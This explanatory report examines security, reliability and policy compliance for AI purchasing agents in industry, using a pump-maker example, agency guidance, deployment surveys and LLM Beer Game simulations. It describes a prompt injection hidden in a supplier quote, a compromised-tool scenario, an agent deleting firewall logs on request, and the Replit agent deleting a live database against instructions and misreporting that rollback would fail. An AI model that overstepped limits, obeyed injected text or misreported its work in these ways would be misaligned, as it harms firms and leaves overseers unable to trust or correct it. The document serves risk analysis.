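# Security, reliability and policy compliance as conditions for deploying AI agents in industry

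## What is an industrial AI agent, and what do security, reliability, trust and compliance mean?

An industrial AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) chooses and carries out a series of actions through other software as part of making, buying or moving goods. It might compare suppliers' bids, plan stock for the coming quarter, place an order, or recommend a new setting for a machine. Industrial firms are beginning to give agents this kind of work, but security agencies, researchers and many of the firms hold that there must first be evidence that an agent is secure and reliable and follows policy. That claim is hard to assess because people often use "secure", "reliable" and "trustworthy" as if they meant the same thing, even though an agent can have one of these properties without the others.

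Engineers built software agents for decades before language models existed. Those agents followed rules or solved optimisation problems, and divided work among themselves through fixed bidding procedures. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the newer kind as a hardware or software entity that acts autonomously in an industrial system to meet specified objectives, with a foundation model (usually a language model) central to how it interprets the situation, decides and acts. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the definitions and boundaries of such agents unclear in manufacturing. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding",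 the software that equips the model with tools.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the model and scaffolding work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as "read this file". If the model requests a tool call, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. The whole sequence of steps on one task is called the agent's trajectory.

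A purchasing agent runs on the same loop with different tools. For example, a manufacturer of industrial pumps might have an agent that can read stock levels and sales forecasts, request quotes from suppliers, and place orders of up to 10,000 euros without approval. Larger orders go to a human buyer. The agent's first tool call shows that 140 shaft seals of a certain type are in stock, and its second returns a sales forecast of 300 over the next six weeks. The agent then requests quotes. The best offer is 12 euros per seal, with a minimum order of 200 and a lead time (the delay between order and usable supply) of four weeks. The model requests the tool call "create purchase order" for 200 seals, for 2,400 euros in total, and ends with a short message to the purchasing department.

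The order matters more than the message because it is now a record in the firm's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the authoritative database for its sales, purchasing, stock, production and accounts. *Anchor* (2026), which presents a test of agents in ERP software, therefore grades the state of the database after the agent has finished.

A fixed program could have placed the same order. Many firms use a rule such as "when stock falls below 150, order 200 from supplier A". It always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read all of it. The rule can't use an email in which supplier A mentions that its factory will close for two weeks in August. An agent can, but it is less predictable. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, warned in guidance written with agencies from four other countries that identical prompts may lead to different actions,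 because the model's output is partly random and the context and surroundings change.

The systems researchers build reflect this trade-off. Henkel and colleagues reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built on foundation models and compared them with an earlier survey of conventional agents. The ability to deal with uncertainty appeared in 42% of the newer systems, 35 percentage points more than in the older ones. Planning fell from 35.6% to 6.5% of the purposes recorded, and scheduling from 15.3% to 4.8%. The reviewers suggest hallucination (plausible but false output) and instability as a possible reason.

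A chatbot may contain the same model as an agent and give the same advice about seals, but nothing happens until a person acts on that advice. NIST distinguishes agents by whether they can make persistent changes outside the system itself, and for that reason it left ordinary chatbots out of its inquiry. Much industrial use of language models still leaves the action to people. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) reports that a carmaker used language models to read thousands of supplier contracts and found volume discounts that its buyers had never claimed. People made every decision, and the savings ran to millions of dollars.

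Other systems go further towards action. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists several agents, including separate ones for comparing bids, searching for suppliers and running a sourcing round from the first requirements to the suppliers' responses. *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, is close to the pump maker's case. Its ordering agent weighs stock, forecasts, lead times and price histories, drafts purchase orders, and submits them to a human for review and approval. The pump maker has removed that last step for orders up to 10,000 euros.

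It is hard to tell how common such arrangements are. Henkel and colleagues placed 75% of the 88 publications at the stage of prototypes and early validation, and only eight at or near operational use. Just seven concerned logistics and supply chains. The published record probably understates current use, because their search dates from September 2025 and firms have reasons to keep quiet about systems that work.

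### Where agents sit in a firm

Engineers often describe an industrial firm's computers with the Purdue Model, a 1990s scheme that stacks them in levels by their distance from the physical process. The lower levels hold operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, and the upper levels hold ordinary business computing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, uses the model to show where firms typically apply AI. The pump factory examples are illustrative.

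| Level | What it contains | At the pump maker | Typical AI, following CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Pressure sensor on a test bench | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that opens and closes the test valve | Small predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or process | Operator's screen for the test bench | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
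| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Production tracking and the archive of sensor data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | ERP system, purchasing, email | Language models and agents for business processes |

The purchasing agent therefore belongs at levels 4 and 5, where most language models in industry operate, often on data exported from the plant below. One reason is that a controller on a test bench has to react within a fixed and very short interval, whereas every turn of the agent loop needs a new response from a large model, often on a distant server. An order for seals, by contrast, can take two minutes without causing problems. Randomness and hallucination also do more harm at the lower levels, where an invented pressure reading could damage a machine before anyone notices the error. *Autonomous Control Leveraging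 LLMs* (2025) also points out that a chemical plant that must control its data and be able to audit its decisions may be unable to rely on an outside provider's closed model.

This placement reflects current engineering practice, but researchers are already testing exceptions. In Yuchen Xia's Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents react to events in a production system and issue control commands through a digital twin, a software model linked to the real equipment. Extra training on control tasks made the commands more accurate. In *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues treat management agents, which work on business data, as only one type of agent, alongside agents connected to production equipment and agents with robot bodies. They expect stricter guarantees wherever an agent's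 actions directly affect machinery.

### Reliability, security, compliance and safety

Reliability means performing the intended function under stated conditions for a stated period, despite ordinary variation and faults. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers) and documented evidence. "The agent gets 99 orders in 100 right" falls short because it doesn't specify what counts as right, for which parts and suppliers, or over how many months. If the firm changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence no longer applies there.

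Suppose the pump maker reruns the seal order on a copy of the same data, and this time the agent orders 800 seals instead of 200. The order costs 9,600 euros, which is within the spending limit, so it goes through and the firm now owns several months' worth of seals. The agent is erratic, even though there was no attack.

Ordinary paperwork can produce similar errors. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent must choose a supplier for a purchase order from eight quotes in random order. Four of the quotes are traps: two superseded quotes with higher prices but shorter lead times, a draft with a lower price, and an approved quote for a different purchase. None of the documents is fraudulent, but an agent that uses the draft price still gets the order wrong.

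Security means preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability when someone is trying to break them. In a prompt injection attack on the pump maker, for example, a supplier might hide a line in its quote stating that the firm has withdrawn all other offers. The scaffolding adds the quote to the prompt like any other tool result, the model treats the line as an instruction, and the order goes to the wrong supplier. The agent may have handled thousands of honest quotes without a mistake. That record would be good evidence that it handles honest quotes reliably, but very little evidence that it would handle this one correctly, because the record measures how often ordinary errors occur, while an attacker searches for the one document that works.

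Official usage is somewhat broader. NIST includes among the security risks of agents cases where nobody has tampered with the model but its behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example because it follows the wording of its goal while defeating the purpose. An agent that deleted supplier records to clear a list of mismatches would be one such case. Under the narrower definition, which requires an adversary, the deletion is a reliability failure. A damaged database needs the same repair under either definition, but the narrower one is more useful for choosing tests.

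Policy compliance means staying within the company rules, contracts and laws that apply to a task, whether or not the task succeeds. If the supplier of the 200 seals is on a sanctions list, the order is illegal even if there was no attacker and the seals arrive on time, at the lowest price, and fit perfectly.

Pan and colleagues would count this order as a reliability failure, since they want the definition of failure to cover policy violations and unauthorised actions as well as wrong results. That is reasonable if "the intended function" means buying seals lawfully. But a firm still needs to count violations separately from failed tasks, because one can rise while the other falls. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments with chains of agents that delegate work to one another. In some of these, violations of authorisation increased as the chain grew longer, even where the agents completed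 more of their tasks. Conversely, an agent that never places an order will never buy from a sanctioned supplier, but the assembly line will stop for lack of seals.

Functional safety is the protection of people, property and the environment from physical harm caused by malfunctioning equipment or controls. CISA uses the word "safety" on its own only in this physical sense. A purchasing agent operates no machinery, but it can still affect functional safety because what it buys ends up inside machines. Suppose an engineer asks for a seal of a given diameter and forgets to mention that the pump will carry acid. The agent orders what the request specified, from a lawful supplier, with no interference from anyone. The seal corrodes and the pump leaks. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a procurement design meant to prevent this. Software turns an informal request into explicit constraints, prompts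 for the operating conditions if they are missing, and marks a supplier's unverified claims as "unknown" until there is evidence for them. The 600 surplus seals, by contrast, were only a reliability failure and endangered nobody.

### Trust

Unlike these four properties, trust belongs to the people who use the agent. It is their willingness to rely on the agent, which evidence may or may not justify, so a buyer can easily be confident in a badly tested agent. The literature often conflates trust with properties of the system. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) collects competing definitions of trustworthy AI, including the European Union's, which requires the system to be lawful, ethical and robust, and another that depends on whether users perceive the system as trustworthy.

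How far to trust an agent therefore depends on how far the evidence extends. A buyer who has checked 300 of the agent's orders for standard parts from familiar suppliers has good reason to rely on the next similar order. Those checks give the buyer much weaker reason to let the agent order castings from a new supplier abroad, where the documents, currency and export rules all differ. A firm can also trust an agent less than the evidence warrants, for example if it still checks every 50-euro order by hand after years without an error.

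### Two supply chains

"Supply chain" has two senses in writing about agents. The ordinary sense is the movement of goods between firms, such as castings, seals and motors going to the pump maker and finished pumps going to its customers. Security specialists also use the phrase for the sources of a piece of software. The purchasing agent's component supply chain consists of the language model, the scaffolding, the connectors to the ERP system and any tools from other companies. CISA advises plant operators to ask their vendors for an inventory of software components and details of the AI models inside their products, including where those models run.

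The two chains meet in the agent, and a problem in one can spread to the other. ASD's ACSC illustrates this with a realistic hypothetical scenario. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing approvals and messages to vendors, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had considered risky. The attacker uses the tool to gain the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look normal, because each action appears under the trusted agent's name.

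## Why do agencies and firms say security must come before deployment?

The scenario of the compromised purchasing tool comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies published on 1 May 2026. The agencies belong to the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. A law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), calls it the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents. The agencies want firms to have controls in place before they give an agent any real power, and many consultancies and security vendors agree. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

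1. An agent acts with authority that a firm has delegated to it.
2. Some of its actions are irreversible.
3. Its errors can spread to other firms and to machines.
4. Present tests cannot rule out failures that are rare but severe.
5. So a firm needs assurance (evidence that the agent will behave acceptably) before it grants the authority.

None of the four premises is obviously false, but each is truer of some agents than of others.

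### Delegated authority

When the pump maker's agent places an order, the ERP system accepts it because the agent's account has the right to buy, without checking who prompted the order. The Five Eyes guidance illustrates the danger with an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on company devices. An insider without special IT rights asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges the more ordinary risk that agents with less human oversight have more room to misread what a user wants.

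Much of this authority is still partial. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The data cover one provider, and its own model, Claude, classified the calls. Firms also seem to be delegating more. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

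### Irreversible actions and the Replit case

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, but nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files. Deploying first and fixing mistakes later is riskier in purchasing. When the pump maker's agent buys seals, its last tool call commits the firm to pay. The supplier may refuse to cancel the order, and the firm may be unable to recover money sent to a fraudster.

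Recovery also depends on someone knowing that it is possible. In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

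The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the system, would not work. He recovered the data anyway, but would have lost it permanently if he had accepted the agent's answer. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that covered database changes.

Replit's agent could build and run software from plain-language requests, but it failed to follow a simple instruction. A better model might fail this way less often, but the remedies Replit announced did not depend on one. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects live data even if the next model also ignores an instruction. The case shows that telling an agent not to do something is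 a poor substitute for removing its ability to do it. It can't show how often such failures happen, because it was one user's experiment, which he described mostly in his own posts.

### Errors that spread

Once a supplier receives a mistaken purchase order, the error has spread beyond the firm. IT Supply Chain's *Chief Supply Chain Officers Must Shift to an Autonomous Business Mindset*, the text of a press release by the research and advisory firm Gartner, says more generally that disruptions can spread quickly through supply chains because the chains move physical goods under real constraints. The Five Eyes guidance describes a similar scenario among agents, in which a small flaw makes several of them pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system strains, some agents hallucinate, and others accept the hallucinated output as true.

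The evidence for this premise is weaker than for the first two, because the scenario is hypothetical and the press release concerns disruptions in general. How far an error spreads depends on who or what receives it. If the pump maker's agent orders 800 seals instead of 200, a sales clerk who knows the customer may phone to check. If the supplier has its own agent taking orders, that agent may buy rubber for 800 without checking. Similarly, a wrong delivery date does little harm on a planner's screen, but more if production software automatically reschedules a line around it.

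### Failures that tests miss

If an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in every 10,000 orders, independently of what came before, a trial of 1,000 orders has about a 90% chance of passing without one (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). A firm that places 50,000 orders a year should then expect five such mistakes annually. That estimate assumes real orders resemble those in the trial. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current security evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

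*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Over twelve months, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that reached customers. The figure doesn't show how many systems passed and worked well, or how serious the failures were. The 140 respondents were also self-selected.

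Still, it is hard to deny that tests cannot rule out rare severe failures, and this is a problem for the argument. A firm that insisted on complete assurance would never deploy an agent, which few people who make the argument want.

The firm can solve this problem by demonstrating that the limits around the agent work. Although the pump maker can't show that its agent will never attempt an absurd order, it can show that the ERP system rejects any unapproved order above 10,000 euros, because that rule is ordinary software that engineers can read and test. The firm then needs confidence in the agent itself only for what those limits don't prevent.

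### What the agencies and vendors recommend

The Five Eyes guidance advises that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, firms should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the pump maker, resilience would mean that buyers can take over when the agent stops. Reversibility would mean cancellation terms with suppliers and restorable records, and containment would mean giving the agent an account that can't access payments or contracts. The agencies accept that these measures reduce the gains from using an agent.

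They also call governance, explicit accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude a good deal of purchasing, but the rest of the document is less strict. The agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents were never used for such actions. They more plausibly mean that low-risk work comes first and anything beyond it needs stronger controls. They even suggest that a firm consider whether it could drop a repetitive task, which may be safer than automating it.

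Firms give similar advice. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* endorses the agencies' guidance and, as its title suggests, promotes Forrester's own AEGIS framework for following it. Gartner's *60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Will Be Resolved Without Human Intervention* (2026) advises supply chain chiefs to start with low-risk decisions and expand autonomy in a controlled way. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security vendor Illumio, told Zorz that an agent whose owner nobody can name "shouldn't be in production".

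This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each source has a reason to favor caution. Illumio gains when firms worry about what agents can access, and Gartner and Forrester sell advice to firms that want to adopt agents carefully. The agencies sell nothing, but they are responsible for preventing breaches, and nobody will blame them if a cautious manufacturer misses out on savings.

### Three meanings of "precondition"

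People who say that security "must" come first may mean a legal requirement, an engineering threshold, or what buyers will accept. The evidence for each is quite different.

The guidance is not legally binding. Binding duties come from statutes, contracts and liability rules, which differ by country and by use. According to its disclaimer, the guidance is general material and should not be treated as legal advice. Crowell & Moring nonetheless predicts that compliance expectations will grow, and advises clients to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

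An engineering threshold is the minimum evidence a competent engineer would require before connecting an agent. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports a clear example from interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software development. One company under safety regulation had built an experimental group of agents that broke down malfunction scenarios and assessed their severity. However, safety-related use required documented limits on the system's behaviour, and a system that can give different answers to the same question could not meet that requirement. One participant explained that engineers in safety-related fields need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they use it daily.

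The claim that security must come before deployment is weaker as a description of what buyers accept. Gartner's *Supply Chain Management Software with Agentic AI Will Grow to $53 Billion* (2026) reports that AI agents have become a common requirement when firms choose supply chain software. The release that IT Supply Chain carried adds that customers increasingly judge supply chain partners on their ability to build autonomous capabilities. In a survey for that release, Gartner found that 8 in 10 executives expected autonomous business to dominate by 2030. In Zorz's report, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Buyers evidently accept agents without full assurance, at least for a while, though they may suffer for it later. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that firms will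 cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of poor cost control, unproven value or weak risk control.

### What deployers do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on working agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use, in fields from banking to retail. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from live systems.

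Reliability was the main obstacle. Some 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Teams made unreliable agents tolerable in production by restricting what the agents could do or who could use them. Some agents could read data and write reports but change nothing, and others served only the firm's own employees, who could catch mistakes. These restrictions are close to the agencies' advice, although the teams adopted them for the sake of correctness. In interviews, the teams put correctness ahead of security and trusted the same restrictions to take care of both. That is optimistic, because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and read-only access does not by itself stop an agent from disclosing what it has read.

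Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common these practices are, and the picture has moved since. The surveys of 2026 seem at first to contradict one another:

- Over half of 3,600 decision-makers said that their AI can act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*.
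- A survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, which *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* cites, found that humans verify 69% of agents' decisions and that about half of agentic projects in large enterprises remain pilots or proofs of concept.
- In VentureBeat's August survey, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards it. Plumb reports that the figure was 75% in July, though from a separate group of volunteers.

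The first two findings are compatible, because an agent that may act alone on one task can still need approval for most others. The drop in the third is harder to interpret. It also appeared among final purchasing decision-makers (from 88% to 61%), so it is less likely to reflect only a change in who responded, but one month's change in a small, self-selected sample is weak evidence.

Supply chain planning appears to be moving slowly towards autonomy. Gibson (2026), in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, reports a Gartner forecast that by 2030 only 5% of organisations automating such planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. Gartner attributes this to the continuing need for human oversight, poor data, and unprepared technology and organisations. Lack of money seems a less likely obstacle, since 83% of the organisations in a Gartner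 survey of 243 senior leaders had already spent at least 3 million dollars on planning automation.

Interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues at 12 companies help explain what the oversight is for. Seven companies used only AI assistants in production, four gave agents narrow tasks, and one ran several agents together. None let agents produce complete software from a general request. Four companies had experiments that went further than anything in regular use. Agents often lacked knowledge that was scattered around the company, and no automated check could establish that their output matched what people had intended. Human review was the check everyone trusted, but it became a bottleneck as output grew. A purchasing department would probably find this harder still, because software can at least be tested, whereas a buyer has no comparable way to tell at once whether the agent chose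 the right foundry.

### Objections and replies

Firms that wait to deploy agents can lose money and time. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, cite an estimate that supply chain disruptions cost 86 billion dollars in 2025, and they argue that agents can cut the time from detecting a problem to responding from days to minutes. Metzger heads industry AI at the business software company SAP, which has an interest in that conclusion, and the estimate includes damage that no agent could prevent. Still, even a small firm can lose staff time by waiting. If the pump maker places 40 small orders a day and a buyer spends five minutes checking each, the checks take three hours and twenty minutes a day. Firms may also be giving their agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs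 of its programming agent nearly doubled within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models were released, which suggests that users were gradually permitting more of what the models could already do.

This is a good argument against checking every 50-euro order, but it is much weaker for the few orders that could ruin the firm, because checking those takes hardly any time.

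Another objection is that the argument holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. Human buyers misread quotes and fall for forged invoices, and nobody demands proof that they never will. The fair comparison is between the agent with its controls and the buyer with theirs, but only 39% of the builders surveyed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues compared their agents with existing software or human work. Of those who did, 83% preferred the agent, but they had gone on to deploy one, so the figure is biased in favor of agents.

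An agent's error rate should be compared with that of human buyers, but equal rates would not show that the agent is as safe. Buyers make different mistakes, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. A single agent has the same weaknesses on every order and can repeat an error all night before anyone arrives at work, so it could cause larger losses even with the same average error rate. The comparison should also include simple software, because a fixed reorder rule may do better than either the agent or the buyers on routine orders for seals.

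Some knowledge about an agent comes only from using it, and this objection is harder for the agencies to answer. Replit announced its new safeguards after a user had lost a database. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of its programming agent let it run without approving each action about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in. A firm that forbade all use until it had complete evidence would never develop this skill.

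But people learn from failures only if they notice them and survive them. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest will find it hard to learn much from an agent's mistakes. Firms could also have known to separate development from live databases without losing one.

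Finally, firms are adopting agents anyway. This doesn't prove the agencies wrong, but it does affect which advice is useful, because a rule that firms ignore protects nobody. On the other hand, controls are easiest to impose at the start. Nandakumara observes in Zorz's article that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, partly because they don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, and then rarely get around to it.

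### Graded deployment

The usual reply to these objections is to grant authority in steps. The Five Eyes guidance recommends gradually increasing an agent's access and independence, and continuously evaluating the agent to decide when to extend or withdraw them. The pump maker might first let its agent draft orders for a buyer to approve, then let it place orders of up to 500 euros with familiar suppliers, and raise the limit only when the records support it. "Assurance before authority" then means requiring enough evidence at each step, with some of the evidence for later steps coming from early use.

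This position is better than a ban or unrestricted use, but it has weaknesses. A clean record on small, honest orders is little evidence of how an agent will handle an attack, and an attacker may wait until the limit is high enough to make an attack worthwhile. Small permissions also add up. A hundred orders of 9,900 euros would each pass the pump maker's 10,000-euro limit but together commit the firm to 990,000 euros, so the firm also needs a cap on the daily total.

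## How do agents fail in a supply chain when nobody attacks them?

Even without an attacker, an agent can over-order on the scale of a hundred orders of 9,900 euros. Stock ordering is prone to this because each order changes the conditions for the next one, so a small misjudgement can grow over several weeks and affect other firms. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, especially an old classroom game in which language models now replace the students.

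### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

In the Beer Game, which dates from the 1960s, four players run a supply chain for beer. A retailer sells to customers and buys from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. Every week each player decides only how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which holding a case in stock costs 0.50 a week and a backlogged case (one that a player owes but can't yet ship) costs 1.00. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Players can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. They all try to keep the cost of the whole chain low.

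The delays cause trouble even after a small change in demand. Suppose customers who have always bought 4 cases a week start buying 8. The retailer orders 12, which covers next week's sales and refills the shelf. Those cases take three weeks to arrive. Until then, only the old orders of 4 come in, so the shelf loses 4 cases a week, and a retailer who forgets the 12 cases on the way orders 16 and then 20. The wholesaler sees orders rise from 4 to 20, assumes demand has quintupled, and orders even more from the distributor. When the beer arrives, everyone has far too much and stops ordering.

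This growth of order swings up the chain is called the bullwhip effect. The usual measure is the variance of one tier's weekly orders divided by the variance of the orders it receives from the tier below. A ratio above 1 means the swings have grown. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) summarises the research on the causes. In 1989 John Sterman traced the swings in his experiment to players who did not fully account for the supply line (goods ordered but not yet received). Hau Lee and colleagues later identified four causes in ordinary business practice: forecasting from incoming orders, ordering in batches, rationing scarce goods, and changing prices. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue then removed all four from the game, but the effect remained.

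The pump maker's agent would make the mistake Sterman described if every Monday it counted the 140 seals in stock but ignored the 200 already on their way.

### Thirty runs of the same game

In each game, Long and colleagues gave all four roles to agents running the same language model. Customers bought 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, changing nothing between runs. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the total cost divided by its mean.

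| Model, with no extra help | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A firm that tried GPT-5 mini once might see a cost well under 4,000, approve the model, and then pay more than twice as much the next time under the same conditions.

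The human baseline came from more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in teams. Long and colleagues report that their best set-up cost 80% less than the average team in a 20-week version of the game, in which the agents also had a budget limit and saw current customer demand. The average exaggerates the agents' advantage because a few teams with very high costs pull it up. The 11 teams that the researchers kept for the 20-week game had a median cost of 1,735, and the best set-up cost about 62% less than that.

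The 25-week comparison is even less reliable because it includes only six teams. The paper gives their average cost as 6,739, but the six listed results average about 6,239 and range from 1,582.5 to 14,755. GPT-5 mini's cost was well below the teams' average but slightly above their median of about 3,530. Qwen-3 4B's average cost almost exactly matched the best team's.

However, the worst failure came from a seventh team of students, which Long and colleagues excluded as an anomaly because its cost of 79,878.5 was about nine times that of the worst model run in the table. The students as a group were therefore less consistent than the agents. But the spread among teams is partly a difference between people, and a firm can identify erratic buyers and move them to other work. The spread in the table comes from one agent given the same instructions every time, so a firm can't reduce it by choosing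 a more consistent copy.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip" when it grows along the chain. The classical measure compares different weeks within one run. Agent bullwhip compares the same week across many runs. If v<sub>k</sub>(t) is the variance, across all runs, of the order that tier k places in week t, the ratio between adjacent tiers is

$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{v_k(t)}{v_{k-1}(t)}$$

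and a value above 1 means that orders have become less repeatable from one tier to the next. Suppose the ratio is 2 at each of the three steps from retailer to factory. The variance of the factory's orders is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the retailer's. In cases of beer the difference is smaller than that sounds, because the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. If the retailer's order for week 15 typically varies by one case between runs, the factory's varies by nearly three.

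The instability can also grow over time within one tier. An order that is slightly too large in week 3 changes the stock, backlog and deliveries that the agent sees in week 6, so two runs that began identically diverge. In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely varied, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and more so as the weeks passed. Regular feedback on their costs did not make the agents steadier.

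Part of the variation in orders normally comes from customers. Long and colleagues separate it from the agents' own contribution with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q_{k,t}) = \operatorname{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}[q_{k,t} \mid D]\right) + \mathbb{E}_D\left[\operatorname{Var}(q_{k,t} \mid D)\right]$$

Here q is the order that tier k places in week t, and D is the whole path of customer demand. The demand-driven part on the right is the variation between demand paths in the agents' average order for each path. The decision-driven part is the variation that remains among runs with the same demand path, averaged over all paths. The growth of this second part up the chain is the "decision bullwhip".

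The 30 runs shared one demand path, so all the variation between them came from the agents' decisions. But the jump in demand from 4 cases to 8 might have provoked those erratic decisions. To check this, Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still varied from run to run, modestly near the retailer and more strongly upstream and in later weeks. The agents therefore destabilised the supply chain even when demand was constant.

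A simplified mathematical model helps explain why. Each tier forecasts demand by giving the latest incoming order a weight λ and its old forecast the remaining weight, and then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to θ times the forecast. Long and colleagues prove that demand variance at tier k, counting up from the customers, is at least Γ to the power of k times its original size, where

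$$\Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, a common choice for a delay of two weeks, Γ is 2.6, and the variance at the factory is at least 46 times that of customer demand. A smaller λ makes the forecasts steadier. As λ approaches zero, Γ approaches 1 and demand passes up the chain almost unchanged.

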